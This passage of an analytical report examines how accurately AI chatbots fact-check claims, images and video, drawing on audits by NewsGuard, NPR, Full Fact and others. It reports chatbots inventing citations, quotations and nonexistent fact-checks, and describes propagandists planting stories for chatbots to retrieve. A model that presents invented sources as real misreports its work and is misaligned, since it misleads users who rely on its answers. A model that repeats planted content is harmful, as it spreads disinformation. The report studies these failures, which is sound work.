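The way an audit counts refusals can even reverse its headline finding. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), which quotes the same audit. The share on which they corrected the falsehood therefore rose from 51 to 65 percent. NewsGuard's monthly reports count refusals as failures, and by that definition the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 percent.

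But the chatbots also became less reliable when they did answer. In 2024, they got about 26 percent of the questions they answered wrong (18 out of 69), and a year later they got 35 percent wrong. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both the extra usefulness and the extra falsehoods to companies giving chatbots access to the web and having them decline fewer questions. The 35 percent figure is the one readers need when deciding how far to trust an answer, because it excludes questions the chatbots declined.

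*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) tested chatbots on false claims favourable to China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

The most serious limit of these audits is that they contain no true claims, so they can't measure how often a chatbot wrongly rejects one. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post on X, it rated the post true 51.4 percent of the time. How often Grok rejects accurate posts matters as much to its users as how often it accepts false ones.

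### Chatbots against search engines

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, August 2026) compared chatbots with search engines, which people often use instead and which also make mistakes. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In mid-July, researchers asked six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

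The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots replied that the premise was wrong.

NPR's fairly strict standard for a debunk required an answer to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI fell short on a story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after treatment there. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so anyone who saw only a screenshot of the top would have had no warning.

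NPR compared chatbots with search engines by how often each failed completely, meaning that nothing challenged the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one sound article was enough to pass, even though a user might never click on it. The chatbots still failed less often, which is a good result given how lenient this rule was to search engines.

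The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time. Those on Microsoft's Bing appeared for fewer than half the questions and mostly failed to debunk the stories.

A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are "rare" and do not represent normal use. That is a fair point about everyday accuracy, since most people's questions do not start from foreign propaganda, but it matters less for fact-checking, where somebody already has a reason to doubt the claim. The wording of a question can also mislead a chatbot on topics other than propaganda. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a test of six commercial chatbots on emerging news in which imperfect prompts made them markedly less reliable. The language of the question can matter too.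 NPR, which asked all its questions in English, cites a *Nature* study in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on what it finds when it searches. One story in NPR's test claimed that a huge number of Taiwanese had signed a petition for their president to resign. ChatGPT's answer noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a NewsGuard audit, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article about eight million signatures from AmigoNews, a site that French investigators have linked to employees of Chinese state media. Morgan Wack, whose work on Grok is discussed above, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The same chatbot will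 therefore have a much higher error rate in an audit of claims covered mainly by dubious sources than in an audit of claims that fact-checkers have already covered.

### Which models the figures describe

No comparable test of the models released in autumn 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. The agreement figures from Renault and colleagues are for Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) still lists ChatGPT-5.2, the version tested in January. NPR's results, the most recent for ordinary chatbots, cover the products as they stood in July.

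A small experiment in *Beyond Verdicts* (August 2026) tested somewhat newer models on scientific claims. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B each identified most of ten recent false claims as incorrect, though ten claims are far too few to estimate an error rate. Their reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers much less consistently, at 64.7 percent for GPT-5, 27.8 percent for Claude and 11.8 percent for Qwen. Reasoning that differs from the humans' can still be sound. In the paper's main set of claims, only 19.0 percent of GPT-5's reasoning matched, but another 62.7 percent still counted as relevant and sufficient.

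DeVerna and colleagues found low scores for models working from memory, but these scores are now mostly of historical interest because the main chatbots can search the web. Their finding that reasoning adds little is also dated, for a different reason. The OpenAI and DeepSeek reasoning models in the study could not search, and the one Google model that combined reasoning with search never cited a page. The study therefore included no model that successfully reasoned about what it had found and then searched again, which is closer to how a reporter works.

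## Pictures, video and breaking news

People mostly ask Grok to check written claims. Wack and Warren found that only 5 percent of the requests it answered in early 2026 concerned whether a picture or video was authentic. That probably understates the share involving pictures or video, because someone who asks whether a clip shows Tel Aviv may doubt the caption rather than the clip. Still, pictures and video feature heavily in the lists of chatbot errors that fact-checkers publish, especially during wars and disasters.

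### How a person places a video

On 8 March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. An account on X posted a video of the fire and claimed it showed "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv, which Iran was attacking with missiles at the time.

A verifier starts by looking for the earliest copy. Reverse image search compares the colours, shapes and textures of a frame with pictures already online, and a copy older than the supposed event proves that the frame doesn't show it. Full Fact used this method to trace footage of another fire, also said to be in Tel Aviv, to a 2022 attack on a fuel depot in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The Glasgow video was new, but Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) explains that staff matched it to a clip from Vyro Media, which the BBC had also used. They also traced a photograph of the fire to a street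 near the station.

If nobody else has published images of the scene, the verifier has to work from the picture or video itself. Signs, rooflines and hills can identify the street. Once the verifier knows the place, the direction and length of a shadow narrow down the time of day, and weather records can rule out a date if the road in the image is wet but no rain fell that day.

The verifier also tries to reach whoever filmed the video, who can describe where they stood and send the original file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that newsrooms contact local witnesses as well as doing technical checks. Sometimes the source says openly that an image is not real. When a picture of a mass funeral for Iranian children spread, Full Fact found that the account that posted the earliest copy had described it as AI-generated and symbolic. A forensics expert also noticed the same portrait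 repeated on several shrouds.

### What reaches the model

A chatbot may never receive the video. If the user pastes a link, the system has to fetch the post and may get only the text. According to *X Search*, xAI's October 2026 documentation for developers who build on Grok, the tool for searching X leaves out pictures and videos unless the developer switches them on. The public Grok account may have different settings. When a video does get through, the model may receive only a series of stills. Google says its Gemini models take one frame per second by default, though some newer ones can go back and examine parts of a video more closely. At that rate, the moment a missile hits can fall between two stills.

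Most chatbots have not searched by image, even when given a clear photograph. For the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten press photographs. The models generally described each picture in words and then searched for those words, which can fit many other pictures. An OpenAI model mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok attributed a photograph of floods in Valencia to Venice because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer, which a reverse image search would have found fairly quickly. GPT-5, the newest model tested, sometimes seemed to search by image and did best, but it was fully right only about a quarter of the time.

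Searching by description is useful when a picture has no earlier copy online. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how the investigative group Bellingcat tested the models on its staff's holiday photographs. Only Google's AI Mode correctly placed a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Even the best models sometimes confidently named the wrong place, but a named town is a good lead because a checker can compare the picture with street imagery.

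A scene's appearance is weak evidence of when someone filmed it, or whether anyone did. Developers build image generators to produce pictures that resemble real ones, so a convincing fake will pass a check based only on how real it looks.

In the first hours after an event, a search may find no reliable report about the footage itself, but it does find similar past events and accurate reports about the present one that make a fake look plausible. In June 2025, Grok said an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Grok had relied on coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that was sound but was about the strikes, not the video.

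Chatbots sometimes don't search for news reports that already exist. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT told Wired that the capture had not happened. The Tow Center asked the same question two days later and got the right answer, which drew on a web search. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) concludes that the fault was probably in the software that determines which questions need a search.

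### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing chatbots on the claims it was checking. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask. Shortly before the fact-check was published, the reporter put the question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), and the team assessed the answers. They asked the question again after publication.

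In five months the trial identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Each is an entry in a list and can cover wrong answers from several models, so the number of wrong answers is higher. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern pictures or video. Grok appears in 23 and ChatGPT in nine. Full Fact does not say how many questions each one answered, but if both answered every question, Grok did much worse.

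Several models accepted AI-generated pictures as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. ChatGPT wrongly matched the Glasgow fire to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. As with the Newsom photographs, precise details did not mean the answer was right.

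On 10 July a cabin window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany, and passengers said they had pulled back a man who was partly outside. A fake picture of the damage then spread, and Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described it as real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* compared it with genuine photographs from the cabin. In the fake, the whole window frame was missing and broken glass covered the seats. The genuine photographs showed neither, and the footwells and oxygen masks looked different. The fake also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark, which in this case indicated OpenAI's tools. OpenAI has a public page that checks for such watermarks, but ChatGPT had still described the picture as real. All three models answered correctly after Full Fact published its article.

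Publishing a fact-check did not have the same effect on the models' answers about a picture of the Earth, supposedly taken through a window of the Orion spacecraft during NASA's Artemis II flight around the Moon. Four of the five models at first called it real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* notes that the window in the picture has five sides, while the real ones have four. Staff searched NASA's galleries and the astronauts' own accounts without finding the picture, and asked NASA, which pointed them to its official images. They also found a SynthID watermark from Google's AI tools. When they repeated the question after publication, Grok used the fact-check and got it right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the picture real, despite the Google watermark.

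A corrected answer could also contain a new error. Grok correctly said that the British prime minister had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, but it attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. After publication, it dropped the quotation but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The trial is good evidence that chatbots depend on human checks for at least some claims. The question stayed the same, but the answer changed after the article appeared, and in several cases the new answer cited the article. Someone who had asked a day earlier, while the picture was spreading fastest, would have received the wrong answer.

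The timing alone would be weaker evidence than the citations, because other outlets may have debunked the same picture in the meantime and a chatbot's answers vary by chance. Full Fact could easily measure that variation by asking each question several times before publication.

The trial can't show how often chatbots are wrong, because Full Fact lists the errors but not the number of questions or correct answers. Thirty-nine errors in 60 claims would be a much higher error rate than 39 in 600. Full Fact's reporters also chose claims that seemed worth checking, so even a full count would not give an error rate for everyday questions.

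A NewsGuard test gives a failure rate for a narrower task. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) removed the visible watermarks from 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, uploaded them to three chatbots, and asked whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. Grok failed on 95 percent of the 40 questions, ChatGPT on 92.5 percent and Gemini on 78 percent, with refusals counted as failures. With the watermarks left in, the rates fell to 30 percent, 7.5 percent and zero, so the chatbots had mostly relied on the watermark. Like NewsGuard's audits of written claims, this test included no genuine material, but in the Tow Center's test every model called at least one authentic press photograph AI-generated.

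### The companies' replies

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but it raised two objections to the method. The reporters had used the company's API, which is meant for software developers and differs from the ChatGPT that most people use. Their prompts also contained links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files.

The objection about links is serious. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale. Answers this wrong suggest that the models had not received the picture. But a system that can't open a picture should tell the user, and people who ask about a post often paste a link. Supplying the file doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, as the Sora test showed. OpenAI told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content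 is AI-generated.

A Google spokesperson also objected to the use of a developer channel and called the Gemini models out of date. The second objection is fair for the two 2.5 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's newest generation at the time, appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries. The objection about the channel may matter more, because Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes a watermark check in the Gemini app that could well have caught the Artemis picture. The check would be little help with roughly half of the visual entries, which involve genuine footage with a wrong caption, or clips from a video game or television drama.

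Google also said it had retested the claims on the Gemini website and that the chatbot had "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were already online, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot would have answered before the fact-checks were published. X did not reply to Full Fact.

### Grok in wartime

Wars combine all these difficulties, and many people ask at once. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok identified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also said a burning building in Nepal was "likely" Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported both errors in an article that The Sun Malaysia published as *Hey chatbot, is this true?*.

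A month later, DFRLab identified nearly 130,000 Grok posts about the conflict between Israel and Iran from 12 to 15 June 2025, about half of which concerned misinformation and verification. It also examined 312 Grok replies to a single post, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport that had drawn more than 6.8 million views. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3 percent placed the damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also misread the writing in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though the only words were "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

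So about one in three people who asked received a false confirmation, and no one could tell from a single reply how Grok had answered the others. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in calling the video inauthentic, though a few replies still treated the video as real. DFRLab also found that Grok was consistently careful about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, saying in each of more than 170 replies that it could not verify the claim.

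A note doesn't always lead a chatbot to correct its answer. In March 2026, real footage showed fire running along drainage canals in Tehran after Israeli strikes. Grok attributed it to a 2017 wildfire in California. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that users added notes and sent Grok the 2017 footage for comparison. X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer in line with the note. Grok replied that it had checked the sources again and repeated the error.

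On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) tracked Grok's answers about one video of the aftermath. On 1 March, Grok told some users that the video came from a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, told others that it showed Kabul in 2021, and later told others that it was from Minab. When asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to an NBC News report with quite different footage and called the two identical. Meanwhile, the journalist Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to a location in Minab.

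The language of the question could change the answer too. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. Grok identified it as Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that part of the answer comes from the words of the question. He advised asking a chatbot only to describe what is visible or read out any text. The airport video suggests that a checker should compare even these answers with the picture.

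Grok also gave correct answers about Minab, often drawing on Factnameh, the Persian-language fact-checking service that ASL19 runs. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* covers a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, up to August 2026. Grok gave three such replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 214 on the next. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh's staff had begun tracing the school footage within hours of the strike, and Grok repeatedly cited their findings to people who asked about it. On 1 March, Grok could give some users those findings and others the incorrect story about Peshawar.

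ASL19 collected only replies that named Factnameh, so its sample favours cases where Grok had found a fact-check, and it does not report what share of the replies were right. The counts therefore show how quickly a chatbot can bring a fact-checker's work to new readers, but not how reliable Grok was during the war. Some fact-checkers' work may never reach a chatbot, since 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations in a global survey cited by ASL19 said they block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did.

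## How much one answer should change a belief

If someone has measured how often a chatbot is wrong, a short rule from probability theory gives the weight its answer deserves. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might be right 80 percent of the time, whether the claim it checks is true or false.

Suppose users ask a chatbot about 1,000 posts, half of which are false. It labels 400 of the 500 false posts as false, but also 100 of the 500 true ones. So 400 of the 500 posts it labels false are false. Someone who thought a post had a 50 percent chance of being false should raise that to 80 percent if the chatbot labels it false.

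Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 posts are false, as might happen if they all came from a weather service. The chatbot calls 80 of those false, along with 180 of the 900 true ones. Of the 260 posts it calls false, only 80 (about 31 percent) are false. The chatbot is as accurate as before, but there are now so many true posts that its mistakes on them outnumber the falsehoods it catches.

The rule behind both results uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1, and 80 percent is odds of 4. For any answer A, with the upright bar read as "given":

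P(false | A) / P(true | A) = P(false) / P(true) × P(A | false) / P(A | true)

This holds because the share of all claims that are false and get the answer A is P(false) × P(A | false), and the share that are true and get it is P(true) × P(A | true). The odds that a claim is false, given the answer, are the first share divided by the second. The last fraction in the formula, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the answer is if the claim is false than if it is true. The odds after the answer are therefore the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

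For the invented chatbot, the answer "false" has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 4. Odds of 1 (50 percent) become 4 (80 percent), and odds of 1/9 (10 percent) become 4/9 (31 percent). The answer "true" has a ratio of 1/4, so it lowers a 50 percent chance that the claim is false to 20 percent.

The odds that a claim is false, before the chatbot answers, depend on the base rate, which is the share of false claims among those being checked. For posts that people ask Grok about, about half is a reasonable guess, since Wack and Warren found that 51.4 percent of Grok's clear verdicts were "true". That figure comes from Grok's own answers, so it would mislead if Grok were strongly biased toward either verdict. If Grok were right 80 percent of the time on both true and false posts, the real share of true posts would be 52 percent.

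A professional fact-checker's queue is different, because editors pick doubtful claims. If 90 percent of the claims in it are false, the answer "true" lowers the odds that a claim is false from 9:1 to 2.25:1. If an editor dropped every claim the chatbot called true, about 69 percent of the dropped claims would be false.

### Putting a number on the ratio

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires two error rates, and many tests report only one. The chatbots that NPR tested debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, so the numerator is about 0.75. The answer "false" would have a ratio of about 15 if they also rejected 5 percent of true stories, but less than 2 if they rejected 40 percent.

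The ratio also has to fit the kind of claim. In the NewsGuard test of Sora videos without watermarks, Grok failed on 95 percent of the questions. If nearly all of those failures were statements that the video was real, Grok called fakes real about as often as it could possibly call genuine clips real. The ratio is then close to 1, so an answer of "real" should hardly change the viewer's belief.

A chatbot's confident tone is weak evidence that its answer is right if it nearly always sounds confident. For the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers gave eight chatbots excerpts from news articles in February 2025 and asked which article each came from. ChatGPT named the wrong article for 134 of 200 excerpts but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. At least 119 of the 185 answers that signalled no doubt were therefore wrong.

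A mixed verdict can also carry some information. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge claims on which Grok had given a mixed verdict. The model could resolve 167 of them, and it found 100 of those accurate. If Perplexity's judgments were right, a mixed verdict from Grok is mild evidence that a claim is true.

Screenshots should count for even less, because someone may have asked the question repeatedly and kept the answer they wanted. If a claim is true, the invented chatbot has a 67 percent chance of saying "false" at least once in five independent tries. If the claim is false, the chance is almost 100 percent. A "false" picked out of five tries therefore has a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4, and raises the probability of falsity from 50 to only 60 percent.

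A reader should also not count the same evidence twice. If someone already believes the councillor's crime figure because of the newspaper headline, a chatbot answer based on that headline gives them almost no new evidence.

### When two chatbots agree

People often ask a second chatbot the same question. Suppose it is also right 80 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the two ratios multiply, so two answers of "false" have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

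Suppose instead that the second chatbot repeats the first one's answer half the time and answers independently otherwise. For a false claim, the first answers "false" with probability 0.8, and the second then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so both answer "false" 72 percent of the time. For a true claim, both answer "false" with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12 percent, so the ratio falls to 6.

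| How often the second repeats the first | Both say "false" if the claim is false | Both say "false" if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio | Chance of falsity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| Half the time | 72% | 12% | 6 | 86% |
| Always | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

Asking more chatbots does not remove the errors they share. If misleading articles lead every chatbot to call the same 5 percent of true claims false, then even a hundred matching answers of "false" are at most 20 times (1 / 0.05) as likely when a claim is false as when it is true.

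An agreement rate alone doesn't show how much the systems copy each other. In Wack and Warren's comparison, the Perplexity model agreed with about 82 percent of Grok's clear verdicts, counting only those it could resolve. Two chatbots that were each right 90 percent of the time and erred independently would agree 82 percent of the time, and two matching answers of "false" from them would be 81 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. Two chatbots that were each right only 80 percent of the time would agree just as often if one repeated the other in 44 percent of cases, but their matching answers would be only 6 to 7 times as likely if the claim were false.

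Different chatbots draw on much of the same material. Developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, and their search tools can return the same pages. For an older claim, the page may well be a published fact-check, as it often was in DeVerna and colleagues' test. If three chatbots all repeat the verdict in the same PolitiFact article, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, even if the verdict is excellent.

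Full Fact's list of chatbot errors has 33 entries from before publication. In 12 of them, products from at least two companies made the same mistake. For example, Grok and two Gemini models all said that a video of a Russian gas explosion showed a fire in Belfast. In three other entries, the companies' products made different mistakes. In one, Grok said a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea, while a Gemini model placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

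Most of the shared mistakes can be explained without a shared source other than the post itself. A false caption can push every system in the same direction, and systems that misjudge whether a picture is real will all give the same wrong answer. The Glasgow fire is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT and a Gemini model both dated the footage to October 2024, a date the post had not given. They may have found the same page, though nobody seems to have traced it.

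Other evidence suggests that chatbots rely on somewhat different sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Stanford HAI's summary of the study reports "dependence on distinct information ecosystems". To the extent that two chatbots search different parts of the press, a bad article is less likely to cause errors in both their answers.

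A checker who wants independent confirmation will do better with a different kind of evidence, such as a police bulletin, than with another chatbot.

### Checking the sources behind an answer

A reader cannot tell whether two answers share a source without knowing what the sources are. Wack and Warren counted only 30.4 percent of Grok answers as naming a source or giving a link, and even that figure is generous, because an answer qualified if it named an outlet without linking to an article. They also did not test whether the sources supported the answers.

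A reader who gets a link can start by opening it, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

A Tow Center test showed that a chatbot can produce a plausible web address for a page that never existed. The Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original in its first three results. It then asked each chatbot for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 questions incorrectly. Grok 3, then in beta, got 94 percent wrong, and 154 of the citations in its 200 answers led to error pages. The results are a poor guide to how often links fail today, because identifying an excerpt is an unusual task, the researchers asked each question only once, and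 the products have changed since.

A dead link does not prove that the chatbot invented it, because publishers move and delete pages. Searching for the headline or looking in a web archive usually shows whether the page existed. Readers who skip this step may blame the publisher. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers given by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, found invented links to its own site and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles.

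A link can work even when the cited page doesn't support the claim. The broadcasters found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers, including missing sources, unverifiable sources, and claims that the cited page did not contain. Gemini raised the overall figure substantially, with such problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

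The broadcasters' questions may have made things worse, because each one told the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible, which could lead a system to attach a loosely related page. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one from 2012 about a mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". A long list of them looks like research but only adds to the pages a checker has to rule out.

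Numbers and quotations are the quickest things to check, since a reader can search the cited page for them. The Swiss broadcaster SRF could not find many of ChatGPT's figures on Chinese exports in either source ChatGPT gave. Of 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotations. In one answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The new wording kept the meaning, but a search for the quoted words would have failed. The same answer included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

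The cited page may also be unreliable. Czech Radio reported that ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a website that the Czech military's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. A reader who consulted both would have seen two companies' products agree on the basis of one bad site. When Full Fact asked a Gemini model about a supposed dispute between Prince William and the mayor of London, the model correctly said there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

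A reputable name does not guarantee a sound source. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to a Telegraph video rather than to the programme. It also attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page, which credited "some media outlets" and referenced a paywalled Le Monde article. A checker without a subscription could not find out who had first made the claim.

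Several links in a chatbot's answer can lead to copies of the same article. The Tow Center found chatbots citing articles that Yahoo News and AOL had republished. If a checker opens three links and finds the same paragraphs in each, they count as one source.

Newer tests don't show whether citations have improved. In the BBC's comparison, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent six months later. The European Broadcasting Union was still citing the October 2025 report when it called for regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about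 elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time. It is hard to tell from that combined figure how often the sources were at fault, and nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presents more reassuring results. It is the first report of a project in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers to the report's 22 questions were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive civic topics. But the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

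### The crowd on Boston Common

On 18 October 2025, large crowds joined "No Kings" protests against President Trump across the United States. The television channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of the rally on Boston Common. By the next day, accounts on X were claiming that the footage was from 2017 and that MSNBC had used it to exaggerate the turnout.

People shared screenshots of Grok's answers and of a Community Note as evidence. Lead Stories reproduced the note, which stated that the video was "from a 2017 Boston protest". An automated account had written the note, which was only a proposal and was labelled "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". In *Examining AI 'hallucinations' and Sunday's Gaza blasts*, a live page from the BBC's verification team, Copeland reported that Grok had repeatedly made the false claim and appeared to have taken it from this note.

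The note linked to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today. A reader who checked only the publishers' names would have found nothing wrong, but according to Copeland, none of the three pages supported the claim that the footage was old. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) points out that Grok also referred to "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist.

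Anyone who saw both screenshots could take them for two confirmations. If Grok was repeating the note, there was only one, a model's draft that volunteers had not yet accepted. Grok's answer also deserved a low ratio of its own, because in September it had wrongly dated new Metropolitan Police footage of a London rally to 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* describes how its staff placed the scene by a statue of the eighth Duke of Devonshire. If a chatbot often calls new footage old, its doing so again is weak evidence that the footage is old.

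The day after the rally, Senator Ted Cruz reposted the Boston footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had broadcast it at about 11:35 a.m. on 18 October. Four Boston stations and one in New Hampshire had shown similar views that day. PolitiFact rated Cruz's statement False, and his post later disappeared.

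Other checkers reached the same conclusion using different methods. Copeland's team ran reverse image searches on several frames and found no copy from before the protest. The signs, tent and stage also matched pictures from local stations. Lead Stories compared landmarks and found that the 2017 crowd had gathered around a bandstand in a different part of the park. It also found live footage that a local station broadcast twenty minutes before MSNBC's, and an MSNBC publicist confirmed the date. Five stations filming the same crowd are unlikely to all be wrong because of one bad web page, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement between Grok and the note.

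Grok eventually switched to the correct answer and began citing the BBC team. But counting the BBC and Grok as two confirmations would have repeated the original mistake, this time in favour of a true claim.

### Planting sources for chatbots to find

The note that misled Grok was probably an accident. Propagandists can also publish false stories so that search tools retrieve them or developers include them in training data. Most of the concern has been about the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. If many of its sites carry one story, a search may seem to turn up many sources, and several chatbots may find the same sites.

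The alarm began with audits by NewsGuard. In 2024 it tested chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites with names such as the "Boston Times". Of the 570 answers, 152 repeated the false stories, 245 debunked them and 144 were refusals, according to a partial breakdown from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a different Russian operation, the Pravda network, about a third of the time.

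In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues used a different set of questions and found much less of the effect. About 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated Kremlin disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They attributed the references mainly to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist, rather than to successful manipulation. NPR's results also point to a limited effect, although its test did not single out stories from the Pravda network.

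Neither side's percentage measures the failure rate in everyday use. NewsGuard selected falsehoods that the network was known to have spread and included leading questions, which makes failures more likely. Alyukov and colleagues' study was small, and its average includes topics with plenty of good reporting, where a planted story has to compete with accurate coverage.

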